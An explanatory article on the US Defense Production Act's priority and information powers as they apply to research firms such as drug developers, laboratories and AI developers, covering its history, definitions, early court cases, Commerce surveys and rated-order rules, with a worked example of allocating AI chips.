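# The Defense Production Act's information and priority powers over research firms

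## What the Defense Production Act is and whom it reaches

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (the Act) is a United States federal law that lets the president direct parts of private industry for national defense. Congress passed it in the first months of the Korean War and has amended it many times since. Two of its powers are compulsory. The priority power, in section 101, lets the president make a company accept a government order and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. The information power, in section 705, lets the president demand reports, records, inspections and sworn testimony. Most of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) counts at least 53 renewals.

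Congress wrote the Act in 1950 mainly with materials and factories in mind. A research firm, meaning a private body whose main product is research or new technology, does not fit easily into that plan. Drug developers, contract laboratories and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) often sell knowledge or skilled work, and working out how much of that the government can command requires a careful reading of the Act's definitions.

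### Seven titles, of which three survive

North Korean forces invaded South Korea on June 25, 1950. In a message to Congress on July 19, President Harry Truman warned that rearmament would require "substantial redirection of economic resources" (Truman Library, 1950). The economy had little slack, with industrial production already 12 percent above the previous year's average, so new military orders would compete with civilian ones. Truman asked for power to set priorities, allocate materials, control inventories, requisition supplies and limit purchases on credit (The Charlotte News, 1950), but not for price control or rationing.

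The U.S. Congress, in the *Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950), gave him more than that. The law of September 8 had seven titles:

- Title I: putting defense orders first and allocating scarce resources
- Title II: taking private property for defense use
- Title III: government finance for new production
- Title IV: ceilings on prices and wages
- Title V: ways to resolve labor disputes
- Title VI: limits on consumer borrowing and on loans for building
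- Title VII: definitions and other general rules, including the information power

*The Defense Production Act of 1950*, a history for the Congressional Research Service (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), traces the law to the First and Second War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942. The 1942 statute included both a power to put defense orders first and a power to obtain the information needed to enforce that priority. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act similarly lets the president collect information "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the rest of the Act.

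Congress let Titles II, IV, V and VI lapse in 1953. Title I still contains the priority power and the allocation power, which lets the president direct the distribution or use of materials, services and facilities. Title III lets the president finance new productive capacity through loans, loan guarantees and purchases. Title VII contains the definitions, the information power and several unrelated authorities, including review of foreign takeovers. For a research firm, the main change in 1953 was the end of Title II, which had let the president take equipment, supplies and facilities in return for just compensation. The president can no longer use the Act to seize a laboratory, but can still control which orders it fills first and, through allocation, how it uses its materials, services and facilities.

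A president can also invoke the Act without compelling anyone. Title III offers money to firms that want it, and Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for activities under the Act since fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Research bodies have been eligible from the start, because the 1950 lending section expressly covered nonprofit research corporations. Section 708, in Title VII, lets competing firms cooperate under government-approved agreements and gives them a defense if they are later sued under antitrust law. President Donald Trump turned to such agreements in June 2026 to bolster weapons deliveries, Bloomberg Government reported in *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026). Firms can decline a Title III loan or a section 708 agreement, but they have no such choice under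 the priority and information powers.

### What counts as national defense

The Act doesn't list the industries that either compulsory power covers. Section 101 applies to any order that the president deems "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and he may impose it on "any person he finds to be capable" of filling it. The information power helps administer the same statute. So whether a president can use these powers on a given firm depends heavily on what "national defense" means.

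In 1950 the Act defined "national defense" as the operations of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other departments "directly or indirectly and substantially concerned with the national defense", plus military aid to allies. A drug maker would have fallen under that definition mainly as a supplier to the military.

The later definition of national defense is much wider. As amended through December 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 1950) defines the term to cover military and energy production, military and critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity". It also includes emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. Amendments in 2009 added homeland security and foreign infrastructure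 assistance.

The Stafford Act defines emergency preparedness as preparing for a hazard to the civilian population or limiting its effects, and an epidemic fits that definition. Critical infrastructure means systems and assets, "whether physical or cyber-based", whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, which Congress took to include economic security and public health. A vaccine for civilians can therefore qualify even if it has no military use, and on a natural reading, software that protects a power grid can too.

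Presidents have used the Defense Production Act's broad scope to respond to civilian emergencies. Neenan and Nicastro list priority orders for natural gas when state utilities faced blackouts in 2001 and for disaster relief in Puerto Rico in 2017. The Congressional Research Service also lists deliveries of baby formula.

The definition is still limited to certain kinds of programs and activities, so the government has to connect an order to one of them. A president could not use the statute to obtain a firm's product for a purpose unrelated to any such program. Congress supplied no test for how closely an activity must relate to a program to be "directly related."

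### Who exercises the powers

Congress gave the powers to the president, who may delegate most of them. *Executive Order 13603* (Obama, 2012) divided the Title I powers among six departments by type of resource, and that basic division remains in place. The Department of Health and Human Services is responsible for health resources, which include drugs, biological products, medical devices and the services and equipment needed to treat people. The Department of Energy is responsible for all forms of energy, Agriculture for food, Transportation for civil transport, and Defense for water.

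The Department of Commerce is responsible for "all other materials, services, and facilities", which covers general industry and, by default, AI developers. The Department of Defense uses the Act more than any other department, but the only resource it is responsible for is water, so it typically places its priority orders under authority delegated by Commerce.

A department usually needs a second official's approval before it can use its delegated Title I power. The secretary of defense, energy or homeland security must first determine in writing that the program is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. Defense decides for military programs, Energy for energy programs, and Homeland Security for all others. For a vaccine order in an epidemic, Homeland Security would approve the program and Health and Human Services would provide the authority over the drug maker. For a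 military contract with an AI developer, Defense would approve the program and Commerce would provide the authority over the developer.

This does constrain departments, but it protects firms only weakly because it comes from a presidential order, which a later president can rewrite. Obama also included the usual clause that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

Departments that hold delegated authority under the Act may use the information power in Title VII, including subpoenas, to carry out that authority once a responsible official has defined the scope and purpose of the inquiry. Obama also directed Commerce to analyze, in cooperation with other departments, whether American industry can support the national defense, which gives Commerce an ongoing reason to ask companies questions.

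### The definitions, applied to research

Almost any research body is a "person" under the Act. Congress defines the term to include "an individual, corporation, partnership, association, or any other organized group of persons", as well as state and local governments. The definition covers firms of any size, whether or not they seek a profit or have ever worked for the government. The Act has a separate term, "defense contractor", which Congress did not use in section 101 or section 705.

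Research firms' best argument rests on the definition of "materials." In 1950 the U.S. Congress listed "technical information, and processes" alongside raw materials and products, with no qualification. Under the amended definition, technical information counts only if it is "ancillary to the use of" some other material, such as a product or a component. Dosing instructions that accompany a drug would count, but a laboratory's unpublished results, wanted for their own sake, probably would not. A government lawyer could still argue that the list is open and the results count, because Congress wrote that "materials" *includes* the listed things but used *means* to define "national defense."

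Congress partly restored what it took away there by adding services to the allocation power, which in 1950 covered only materials and facilities. Services include any effort "needed for or incidental to" the "development, production, processing, distribution, delivery, or use" of an industrial resource or a critical technology item, so development work is expressly covered. Research is not on the list, although Congress wrote "research and development" elsewhere in the Act. The omission may not matter much, because services also include effort for "other national defense programs and activities".

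Both terms in that definition are broad. "Industrial resources" are materials, services, processes or manufacturing equipment "needed to establish or maintain an efficient and modern national defense industrial base". A "critical technology" includes "any technology designated by the President to be essential to the national defense". The definition gives no criteria for this designation. However, a critical technology *item* must be a material that uses or derives from the technology, so the limit on bare information applies here too.

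These definitions directly affect the allocation power, because Congress limited it to materials, services and facilities. Section 101 does not limit the priority power in this way and refers only to "contracts or orders". But Obama delegated both powers for materials, services, facilities and other named resources. Going by the wording, the priority power is therefore slightly broader when a president uses it personally than when a secretary of commerce does.

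The Act clearly covers a drug developer's finished doses, which are both products and health resources. Work on an unfinished drug is a service if it supports a qualifying program. It is less clear whether the Act covers manufacturing know-how that the government wants to give to a competitor, because that know-how is ancillary to *making* the drug and the definition refers to *use*. The government might argue that the know-how is ancillary to using the ingredients. Congress barred the use of Title I to make private parties help with chemical or biological warfare, unless the president or a cabinet-level designee authorizes it.

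A university laboratory counts as a "person" under the Act, whether the university is private or belongs to a state. Its buildings are "facilities", and testing samples under contract is a service. Section 101 excludes employment contracts, so the government cannot use it to make a particular scientist take a job. A priority order would also have little to apply to at a laboratory that produces papers and has no customers.

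The definitions apply least clearly to AI developers. None of them mentions software, data or computing. Paid access to a finished model looks like a product or a service, and a data center is a facility. The model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work, could be a product or technical information. Technical information on its own falls outside the listed materials. Building or altering a model is development, and so plausibly a service, but whether a firm must accept an order for that work is a separate question.

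The information power avoids most of these difficulties. Under section 705, the government can obtain information from "any person" if it is necessary or appropriate to administering the Act, which expressly includes studying the industrial base. Congress defined that base to include domestic sources that "would be reasonably expected to provide" materials or services for national defense. A laboratory or AI developer that has never sold anything to the government can be such a source. In 2023, President Joe Biden relied on section 705 to make AI developers report large training runs, the computations that produce their models.

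## How the government compels information, and what it asked for before AI

The information power comes from section 705 of the Act, which is codified in the U.S. Code under the title *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. During the Korean War, officials used it to check whether businesses were obeying price ceilings. Since the mid-1980s, the Department of Commerce has used it to study whole industries, and can send questionnaires to laboratories and universities as well as factories.

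### What officials may demand

Section 705 entitles the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". A subpoena is a formal order to a particular person to testify or produce documents. A regulation can instead put a standing duty on every firm of a certain kind, which is how Commerce later proposed to collect reports from AI developers. The president may make a person:

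- provide information
- write reports
- keep records
- open books, records, premises or property to inspection
- testify under oath

Under the Defense Production Act, officials can require a laboratory to hand over its files, write a report it would not otherwise have written, or keep records of future work for later review. They can also inspect its premises and equipment and question its scientists under oath.

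Section 705 doesn't mention experiments or tests. A drug developer with no data on how its product behaves in heat could truthfully report that it has none. Officials might argue that the power to require "reports" lets them make the developer run the test and report the result. That argument looks weak, because the other powers the section lists are all ways of finding out or preserving what a person already has or knows.

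The president can obtain only information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforce or administer the Act. Since "appropriate" is enough, he doesn't have to show that the government needs the information. The words "in his discretion" also leave a court little room to second-guess his choice. The required link to the Act is a firmer limit. Officials could not use section 705 to get a company's records solely to collect taxes, for example.

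Congress also told the president to issue regulations that impose two preconditions on using the power. A competent official must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must have assurance that no federal or other responsible agency can supply "adequate and authoritative data" on the subject.

A few smaller protections cover how officials collect evidence. A person doesn't have to take an original document anywhere if they supply a certified copy in advance or agree with the government on what it contains, so a laboratory can keep its notebooks on site. Anyone who receives a subpoena may bring a lawyer and make a record of their testimony.

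### What happens to a firm that refuses

If someone refuses to obey a subpoena issued under section 705, the government must apply to a federal district court to enforce it. The court can order the person to testify or produce the documents, and can punish disobedience of that order as contempt. The attorney general controls all litigation under the Act, so an agency that wants to enforce a demand needs the Justice Department to take the case.

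Prosecutors can separately charge a person who willfully fails to do what section 705 requires. The penalty is a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. An honest mistake in a report would not count as willful. In 1992 Congress raised the maximum fine from $1,000, and a pending bill would raise it again. Because $10,000 is trivial for a large company, the possible prison term and the risk of contempt, for which section 705 sets no maximum punishment, matter more.

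Section 706 also lets the government ask a court to order compliance if the president judges that someone has violated the Act or is about to. Such an order can enforce any duty under the Act, including a duty to write reports or admit inspectors.

### The confidentiality rule and its exception

Firms that reveal trade secrets under section 705 get some protection. Nobody may publish or disclose the information if the president deems it confidential or the firm requests confidential treatment. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalty as a firm that willfully refuses to answer.

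The exception lets the president release the information after determining that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Section 705 gives the firm no right to notice or a hearing first. Congress now defines national defense so broadly that a president could plausibly apply the exception to data about a drug shortage or a flaw in power-grid software.

Section 705 also restricts only the publication and disclosure of the answers. It sets no separate limit on how officials may use them, and it is unclear whether passing them to another agency counts as disclosure.

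### Price control and the first court cases

The government set up the Office of Price Stabilization in January 1951 to run the price controls in Title IV. The office worked through 14 regional and about 90 district offices, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*. Its regulations required sellers to keep records of what they had charged between December 19, 1950 and January 25, 1951, and of what they charged afterwards. Sellers kept these records until an investigator asked to see them.

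Several businesses refused to cooperate, and the price office took them to court. None of them did research, but the same wording in section 705 covers both laboratories and car dealers, so the rulings are still a guide to what a research firm could argue.

The Rosenthal Packing Company of Fort Worth, Texas, complained of great inconvenience, and its staff wanted their lawyer present while investigators took testimony. In *In re Compton* (1951), the District Court for the Northern District of Texas rejected both objections and required the company to admit the investigators without its lawyer. The judge wrote that "neither inconvenience, expense, nor harassment" could defeat the right to investigate. Congress added the right to a lawyer six months later, in June 1952.

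A bag and burlap company in western New York invoked one of the two preconditions when the price office demanded its sales invoices in May 1952. It argued that officials could get the same information from others in the trade, and that section 705 violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The District Court for the Western District of New York upheld section 705 and enforced the demand in *In re Bleichfeld Bag & Burlap Co.* (1952). The judge accepted the local director's sworn statement that no agency had the data, and found that only the company had a complete set of its own invoices.

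Under that reasoning, the precondition has limited use. A drug developer could point out that it had already sent the same trial results to the Food and Drug Administration. Pointing to a competitor would not help, because the precondition concerns data that agencies hold.

The fullest ruling came from a dispute with Westside Ford, a Seattle car dealer. In March 1952 the dealer let agents examine its records for about ten days, then refused further inspection when the agents proposed to microfilm the records. The price office subpoenaed documents on every new car the dealer had sold since December 1950. The dealer ignored the subpoena and lost in the trial court, then again in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in *Westside Ford, Inc. v. United States* (1953).

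The dealer mainly argued that the official statement of scope and purpose was too broad to define anything, since it covered every rule on new-car prices and every new-car sale. The judges agreed that it was that broad but accepted it anyway. They reasoned that the price rules were so complex that investigators could not know in advance how a seller might have broken them. Officials also did not have to show the dealer the statement. In the judges' view, its purpose was to make the agency think before it used its powers and to prevent aimless inquiries. A firm that receives a demand can therefore insist that there be a statement, but it will struggle to win by attacking its contents.

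The Ninth Circuit settled several other points in the government's favor:

- Investigators do not need probable cause to believe that the firm has broken the law.
- They may copy or photograph documents, although section 705 mentions only inspection. The judges read it as giving officials "discretion as to the means of investigation as well as the subjects of investigation".
- They may demand records that could turn out to be irrelevant. The dealer had a plausible argument that its repair costs had no bearing on price ceilings, but the judges declined to settle the question before the facts were known.

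The judges did recognize one constitutional limit, which is that a demand can amount to an unreasonable search if it is too vague or asks for documents irrelevant to the inquiry. However, courts often narrow an excessive subpoena and then enforce what is left. The trial court made a similar concession to Westside Ford by barring microfilming and letting the records stay on the dealer's premises. A research firm that objected to the breadth of a demand could reasonably hope for similar treatment, but probably wouldn't escape the demand altogether.

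Another Seattle car dealer invoked the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. At the time, Section 705 gave immunity from prosecution to individuals who claimed the privilege and then had to give evidence. In *Wockner v. United States* (1954), the Ninth Circuit held that neither the privilege nor the immunity covered records that a valid regulation required the business to keep. Congress removed the immunity clause in 1970.

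Wockner had also relied on a 1952 amendment that excused sellers from reporting sales below the ceiling if they certified those sales to the president. The judges held that Congress meant only to spare sellers some paperwork, and that investigators could still inspect the books.

The *Wockner* ruling makes the power to require record-keeping more important, because the government can order a class of firms to record something and later inspect the records. If a valid regulation required laboratories to log accidents, a scientist who ran a laboratory could not refuse to show its log on the ground that it might lead to prosecution.

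The government also kept some of its enforcement powers after wage and price controls expired on April 30, 1953. Congress gave the president the powers in section 705 for as long as the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards. In *Allen v. Grand Central Aircraft Co.* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court let officials continue an inquiry into an aircraft company that had allegedly paid about $750,000 above the wage ceilings. The justices named section 705 among the provisions that still supported enforcement of the expired controls, although the case was about a hearing, not a demand for records.

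After price control ended, Congress gave stronger protection to the information that the price office had collected. The *Defense Production Act Amendments of 1953* (1953) deemed all of it confidential, whether or not firms had asked, unless officials had made it public before April 30. Officials could share it with Congress and the Justice Department, but with no other federal agency unless the president decided that the national defense required wider sharing. Congress repealed this special rule in 1992. The rule's explicit ban on sharing with other agencies never applied to information that the government collected for other purposes.

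### From price checks to industry studies

In the mid-1980s, Commerce began requiring firms to answer surveys to find out whether an industry could supply what the country would need for its defense. Price investigators checked whether an individual business had broken a rule, but a firm that obeyed every law could still have to answer the surveys' detailed questions about its costs, suppliers and research.

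For almost two decades, section 705 did not mention such studies, so Commerce had to rely on the general words about administering the Act. A reluctant company could have argued that studying an industry's health is not part of administering it. Congress removed that argument in December 2003 by specifying that the power "includes the authority to obtain information in order to perform industry studies" of whether the American industrial base can support the national defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs the surveys, describes the 2003 language as clarifying existing authority. That reading fits both the word "includes" and the department's practice over the previous two decades.

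A study can also serve partly as a security investigation. In 2011 Commerce sent a compulsory survey to telecommunications companies, including AT&T and Verizon, about the foreign-made equipment and software in their networks. Officials were worried about Chinese espionage and also asked about security incidents, such as the discovery of unauthorized hardware. Because these companies mostly bought their equipment rather than making it, the survey measured the country's exposure to its suppliers more than its capacity to produce.

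### One survey from request to enforcement

BIS set out its survey procedure in a final rule in the Federal Register (2015). The rule became 15 CFR Part 702 in the Code of Federal Regulations. The draft drew only two public comments, and neither led to a change. One was largely about insurance law. In the other, the commenter recalled the government using the Act in 2011 to seize equipment from telecommunications companies, and BIS replied that it does not seize property under the Act in connection with criminal charges.

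A survey starts with a request from another part of the government, usually an office in the Department of Defense, the armed services, the Department of Homeland Security or NASA, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base* (2025). In November 2026, for example, BIS and the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) launched a survey on additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing. The military wants to print spare parts and hard-to-find components, Newsroom America reported in *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026). The military first has to approve the raw material, machine, software and finished shape together, which can take years of testing.

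To meet the two preconditions, BIS must then establish the survey's scope and purpose and check that the questions don't duplicate adequate data from another authoritative source. Only data available to BIS counts, so if another agency has the same information but won't or can't share it, BIS may ask the firm again.

BIS and the requesting agency together choose whom to ask. BIS looks for people who are likely to have relevant information because of their role in "researching, developing, consulting or advising on" a product or technology, as well as in making, selling, buying or using it. The connection can be remote, as in BIS's example of a supplier several transactions removed from the final product. The rule also expressly covers nonprofit organizations and academic institutions, and a note adds labor unions and charities. A university group that studies metal powders could thus receive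 a survey about 3D printing even if it has never printed a part for anyone. The 2026 survey has a narrower target of about 500 manufacturers, producers of printers and materials, and service providers.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget then reviews the survey under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which is meant to limit the burden of government forms. The office has given BIS a generic clearance, a standing approval for surveys of this type, which shortens the process. In a follow-up notice in August, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) listed the surveys' usual subjects as employment, supply chains, finances, production, technology, research and development, investment, competition and export controls.

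The Paperwork Reduction Act also lets firms decline to answer a survey it covers, without penalty, if the form doesn't display a valid control number from the Office of Management and Budget. BIS normally prints the number and its expiration date on the cover page.

The firm receives a letter explaining the survey's aims and deadline. The 3D-printing notices, which began going out on November 16, 2026, direct firms to questions about capital spending, how heavily they use their machines, where they get powders and other raw materials, and how they integrate software. An official of the firm normally has to certify that the answers are complete and correct. Surveys can also include requests for forecasts, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says on its *Industrial Base Surveys* page that it treats these as speculative. It also says there that individual answers will not affect a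 firm's eligibility for government funding.

A firm must answer BIS's questions in the detail requested. If BIS asks for specific figures and the firm sends only totals, BIS treats the response as noncompliant. If it asks which customers buy a certain product, the firm has to name them. A nondisclosure agreement doesn't excuse the firm from answering, because the duty to answer under the Act overrides private contracts. A contract laboratory, whose business depends on keeping its clients' projects secret, would have to reveal those projects to BIS and rely on the confidentiality rule to keep them from anyone else.

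BIS may exempt a firm that:

- has no physical presence in the United States
- has no direct or indirect association with the subject of the survey
- closed more than 12 months before the survey arrived
- has been in business for less than a year
- faces extenuating circumstances that make a response impractical

BIS may also grant an exemption if answering would take too much time. Some young research companies will qualify because of their age, but the exemption is at the agency's discretion. Applying for one doesn't extend the deadline, so BIS advises firms to keep working on their answers until they hear back. Only firms making reasonable progress can get an extension, which usually lasts no more than two weeks.

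If the answers are incomplete, BIS can return them with a new deadline. If the firm still doesn't comply, BIS can issue a subpoena, and the Justice Department can go to court. The rule assumes that a judge may order the firm to submit the completed survey. Section 705 provides only for orders to testify or produce documents, so a firm could object that a survey response it hasn't written is not yet a document. The objection would probably fail, because the Ninth Circuit found in *Westside Ford* that the courts' power to enforce inspections comes from section 706, which covers any duty under the Act. The same reasoning would apply to a duty to answer questions.

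BIS then turns the answers into findings and policy recommendations. For 3D printing, the two departments plan a joint strategy based on combined data. They also plan to use the results to set common standards for approving parts and to direct investment. A firm that answers may therefore benefit, especially if it is a small supplier that can't afford years of testing. Individual answers stay confidential and are exempt from public requests for government records under the Freedom of Information Act. As under section 705, this protection has an exception for national defense. The Commerce under secretary who heads BIS decides whether to apply that exception to survey data.

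The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated in June 2025 that its surveys would reach 28,000 respondents a year and take each of them 8 to 14 hours. At an average of 11 hours, the total is 308,000 hours a year, or the work of about 154 people employed full time at 2,000 hours a year. The bureau put the annual cost to the public at zero dollars. The 308,000 hours cover the whole survey program, and the 500 firms in the 3D-printing survey would account for only about 5,500 of them at the average time. A large company can easily spare a day and a half of staff time, but at a laboratory with five employees the task may fall to the person who runs the experiments.

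### A voluntary request backed by a threat

The government sometimes asks for information without invoking the Act, while keeping the option to compel it. During the chip shortage of 2021, Commerce asked semiconductor makers and their customers about inventories, orders and bottlenecks. The request was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she would require answers if companies did not respond. Chip makers in Taiwan and South Korea worried about exposing their customers' secrets. More than 150 companies and other organizations answered by the November deadline or soon after.

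Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, the largest contract chip maker, responded but left out information about individual customers. If BIS had requested customer-level figures in a compulsory survey, the rule for such surveys would have allowed BIS to reject that response. Commerce still learned enough to report in January 2022 that buyers' median inventory of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' supply in 2021.

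## How a priority order works

A priority order can change which customers a firm serves next week, while answering a survey takes only some staff time. In section 101 of the Act (*Priority in contracts and orders* in the U.S. Code), Congress granted the priority power but left the procedure to the departments that exercise it.

Since 2009, Congress has required those departments to publish rules. Commerce's rules, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS), date from 1984. They apply to AI developers and the cloud companies that rent computing power to them. Orders to drug developers fall under parallel rules from the Department of Health and Human Services.

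The DPAS rules below for individual orders were in force in May 2025, when the website CustomsMobile reprinted them. The eCFR's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, from the government's online edition of its regulations, shows that some part of DPAS changed again in July 2026.

### Who may place a rated order

A firm usually encounters the priority power through a rated order, which is an ordinary contract or purchase order that carries a government rating. Commerce lets other agencies, including the Department of Defense, rate orders for approved programs. An agency can also add a rating to a contract it has already signed, and the supplier must then give that contract preference from the day it receives the change. If an AI developer sold the military a year's access to its model on ordinary commercial terms, the military could rate the contract halfway through the year.

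Private companies also place rated orders, because a company that receives one uses the same rating to buy what it needs to fill it. *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) describes the system as covering contracts between private parties as well as contracts with the government. A company that hasn't received a rated order needs explicit authorization to place one, however important its research is.

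DPAS also bars a buyer from using a rating to get goods earlier than it needs them, or to get more than it needs, unless the supplier's minimum order is larger. The buyer needs separate permission to use a rating for production equipment or for expanding a plant. A laboratory with a rated testing contract could use the rating to buy chemicals for the tests, but would need that permission to use it to build a second laboratory.

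### What the order must contain

A rated order must include:

- a priority rating
- a delivery date or dates
- the signature of someone authorized to place rated orders
- a statement that the order is certified for national defense use and that the supplier must follow DPAS

An order missing any of the four elements is unrated, according to the Department of Commerce's (2025) guide for suppliers. "As soon as possible" doesn't count as a delivery date. If a supplier moved an unrated order ahead of other customers' orders and those customers sued, DPAS would not protect the supplier.

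The rating combines a priority symbol, either DO or DX, with a code for the program. In the rating DO-A7, for example, A7 stands for defense electronics and communications equipment. DX orders take priority over DO orders, and both take priority over unrated orders. Orders with the same priority symbol rank equally, whatever their program code.

The Department of Defense puts DO ratings on the vast majority of its contracts, according to the National Defense Industrial Association. A DO rating is routine and doesn't imply an emergency. The secretary of defense gives very few programs the higher DX rating. Commerce can also issue a directive, which instructs a particular firm and takes precedence even over DX orders.

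### When a supplier must accept an order and when it can refuse

A supplier must normally accept every rated order it receives. It has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order, and must give its reasons if it refuses. An order for emergency preparedness can set a deadline as short as 12 hours if a hazard is imminent, or six hours if it has already occurred.

The supplier can't charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, or impose different terms. The government therefore gets priority at the normal price.

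A supplier must refuse a rated order for a date it can't meet, and offer the earliest date it can. Existing commitments to unrated or lower-rated customers don't excuse missing the date, because the supplier is supposed to postpone those customers' orders. The supplier must also refuse a new DO order that would interfere with a DO or higher-rated order it has already accepted, and again offer a later date.

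A supplier may also choose to refuse, as long as it doesn't discriminate among customers, if:

- the buyer won't or can't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment
- the order is for an item the supplier doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform
- the supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years
- the buyer, unless it is the US government, makes the item or performs the service itself
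- filling the order would violate another Commerce order under the Act

The exception for items not supplied and services not performed is the most useful to a research firm. A contract laboratory that tests drugs for toxicity could use it to refuse to invent a drug, but not to refuse another toxicity test. Many requests would fall between these two cases. If the government ordered a test of a nerve agent antidote from a laboratory that had tested hundreds of other compounds, the government would describe the service as toxicity testing, while the laboratory might describe it as antidote testing, which it had never done. The rejection rules contain no criterion for choosing between the two descriptions.

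Congress did not write this exception into section 101, and Commerce can direct a supplier to accept an order despite it. Whether the Act itself lets the government compel a firm to supply something new is disputed. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that it does, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), which draws on work by James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces. Baker objected that Congress should have stated such a power clearly if it meant to grant one.

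The Act's wording offers some support to both sides on whether the president can make a firm accept an order for a product it has never sold. Congress let him choose any person he finds "capable" of the work, and a firm can be capable of making something it has never sold. But the same sentence allows him to compel acceptance only "for the purpose of assuring such priority". That suggests Congress had in mind firms that might otherwise serve other customers first, which less naturally describes a firm that has never offered the product.

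The exception for regular terms lets a laboratory require advance payment if it requires it of every customer. One issue in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with the AI developer Anthropic was whether a developer's restrictions on how customers use its model count as regular terms.

Even small sales weaken the exception for items a firm makes for itself. A supplier that has sold some of an item in the past two years must accept rated orders up to the quantity or the share of production it sold, whichever is greater. Suppose a laboratory made 500 vials of a chemical over two years and sold 50 of them. If it now makes 1,000 vials, it would have to accept rated orders for up to 100, because it sold a tenth of its earlier production and a tenth of 1,000 is more than 50.

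### Rescheduling other work and passing the rating down

After accepting a rated order, a supplier must arrange its work to meet the delivery date. It has to disturb other orders only if it can't meet the date otherwise, but it must then divert goods from unrated customers, even goods that are finished and ready to ship. If it can't buy a component in time, it must use components from its own stock, and may then place a rated order to replace them.

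If a supplier has accepted two orders of equal rank and they come into conflict, for example because a machine breaks down, it fills the one with the earlier delivery date first. If the dates are the same, it starts with the order it received first. A supplier that still can't resolve the conflict should ask Commerce for help. It must immediately tell any customer whose rated order is delayed, and give the reasons and a new date.

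The supplier must pass the rating on to its own suppliers, who must do the same with theirs. If a company receives a DO-A3 order for a navigation system and needs semiconductors to build it, it must order the semiconductors with a DO-A3 rating. It may leave the rating off a small purchase if the goods will arrive on time without it. The limit for these purchases is $125,000 or half of a standard federal purchasing threshold, whichever is greater.

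A rating can cover services as well as goods, so an AI developer with a rated contract could use it to get ahead in the queue for computing time. But employment contracts are excluded, so the developer couldn't use the rating to hire a competitor's engineers.

DPAS has no authority outside the United States, according to Commerce's guide. An American company that designs chips but has them made in Taiwan would have to accept a rated order for them, but the rating would not move the order up the queue at the Taiwanese factory. The government may therefore still have to wait for products with foreign suppliers.

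### Penalties, and protection from other customers

The U.S. Code's *Penalties* sets a maximum fine of $10,000 and a maximum prison term of one year for willfully violating Title I or the rules under it, the same as for refusing to provide information. DPAS also implements a separate priority power in the Selective Service Act, the military draft law. Where that law applies, the maximums are $50,000 and three years, according to a health-department rule that PocketLaw reprints as *Violations, penalties, and remedies*.

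Honest mistakes are not crimes, but Commerce can tell a firm in writing what to correct and may treat a failure to do so as a willful violation. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, as it can with demands for information, under the enforcement rules reprinted by CustomsMobile.

A supplier that complies by putting a rated order first may break its contract with someone else. Section 707 of the Act therefore protects a person from damages or penalties for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from compliance. The protection applies even if a court later finds the order invalid.

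Section 707 doesn't excuse everything a supplier does while it has a rated order. If the supplier needed to delay one customer but delayed three, the other two could argue that their losses didn't result from compliance. It is unclear whether the section protects a manufacturer from claims by people injured by a defective product that the government ordered it to make.

### An example with AI chips

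Suppose a cloud provider has 10,000 AI chips to rent for a month. An AI developer has booked 8,000 of them for a training run under an ordinary, unrated contract, and the other 2,000 are available.

A DO order then arrives for 5,000 chips. The provider uses the 2,000 free chips first and takes 3,000 from the developer, which keeps 5,000. A DX order for 4,000 chips arrives next. The provider can fill both rated orders, which total 9,000 chips, but only 1,000 remain for the developer.

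If the DX order is for 6,000 chips instead, the rated orders total 11,000, more than the provider has. The DX customer gets all 6,000, the DO customer gets the remaining 4,000, and the developer gets none.

| Rated orders received | Chips for DX customer | Chips for DO customer | Chips for AI developer | Free chips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| DO for 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
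| DO for 5,000 and DX for 4,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| DO for 5,000 and DX for 6,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |

An order's rating matters as much as its size. If the order for 6,000 chips had carried a DO rating, the provider would have had to refuse it for that month, because the first DO order left only 5,000 chips. It would have offered the buyer the earliest date it could supply all 6,000. The developer would have kept its 5,000 chips unless the buyer settled for fewer that month.

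In this example, the developer is the customer whose order is delayed. Section 707 would stop it from recovering damages from the cloud provider for the delay, but it might still get a refund for computing time it never received, since a refund isn't obviously "damages or penalties".

Another research firm could benefit from the same orders. The DX customer might be a second AI developer working on one of the few DX-rated military programs that has passed its rating down to the cloud provider. That developer would then take chips from a competitor at the normal price, but only for the work its military contract requires.

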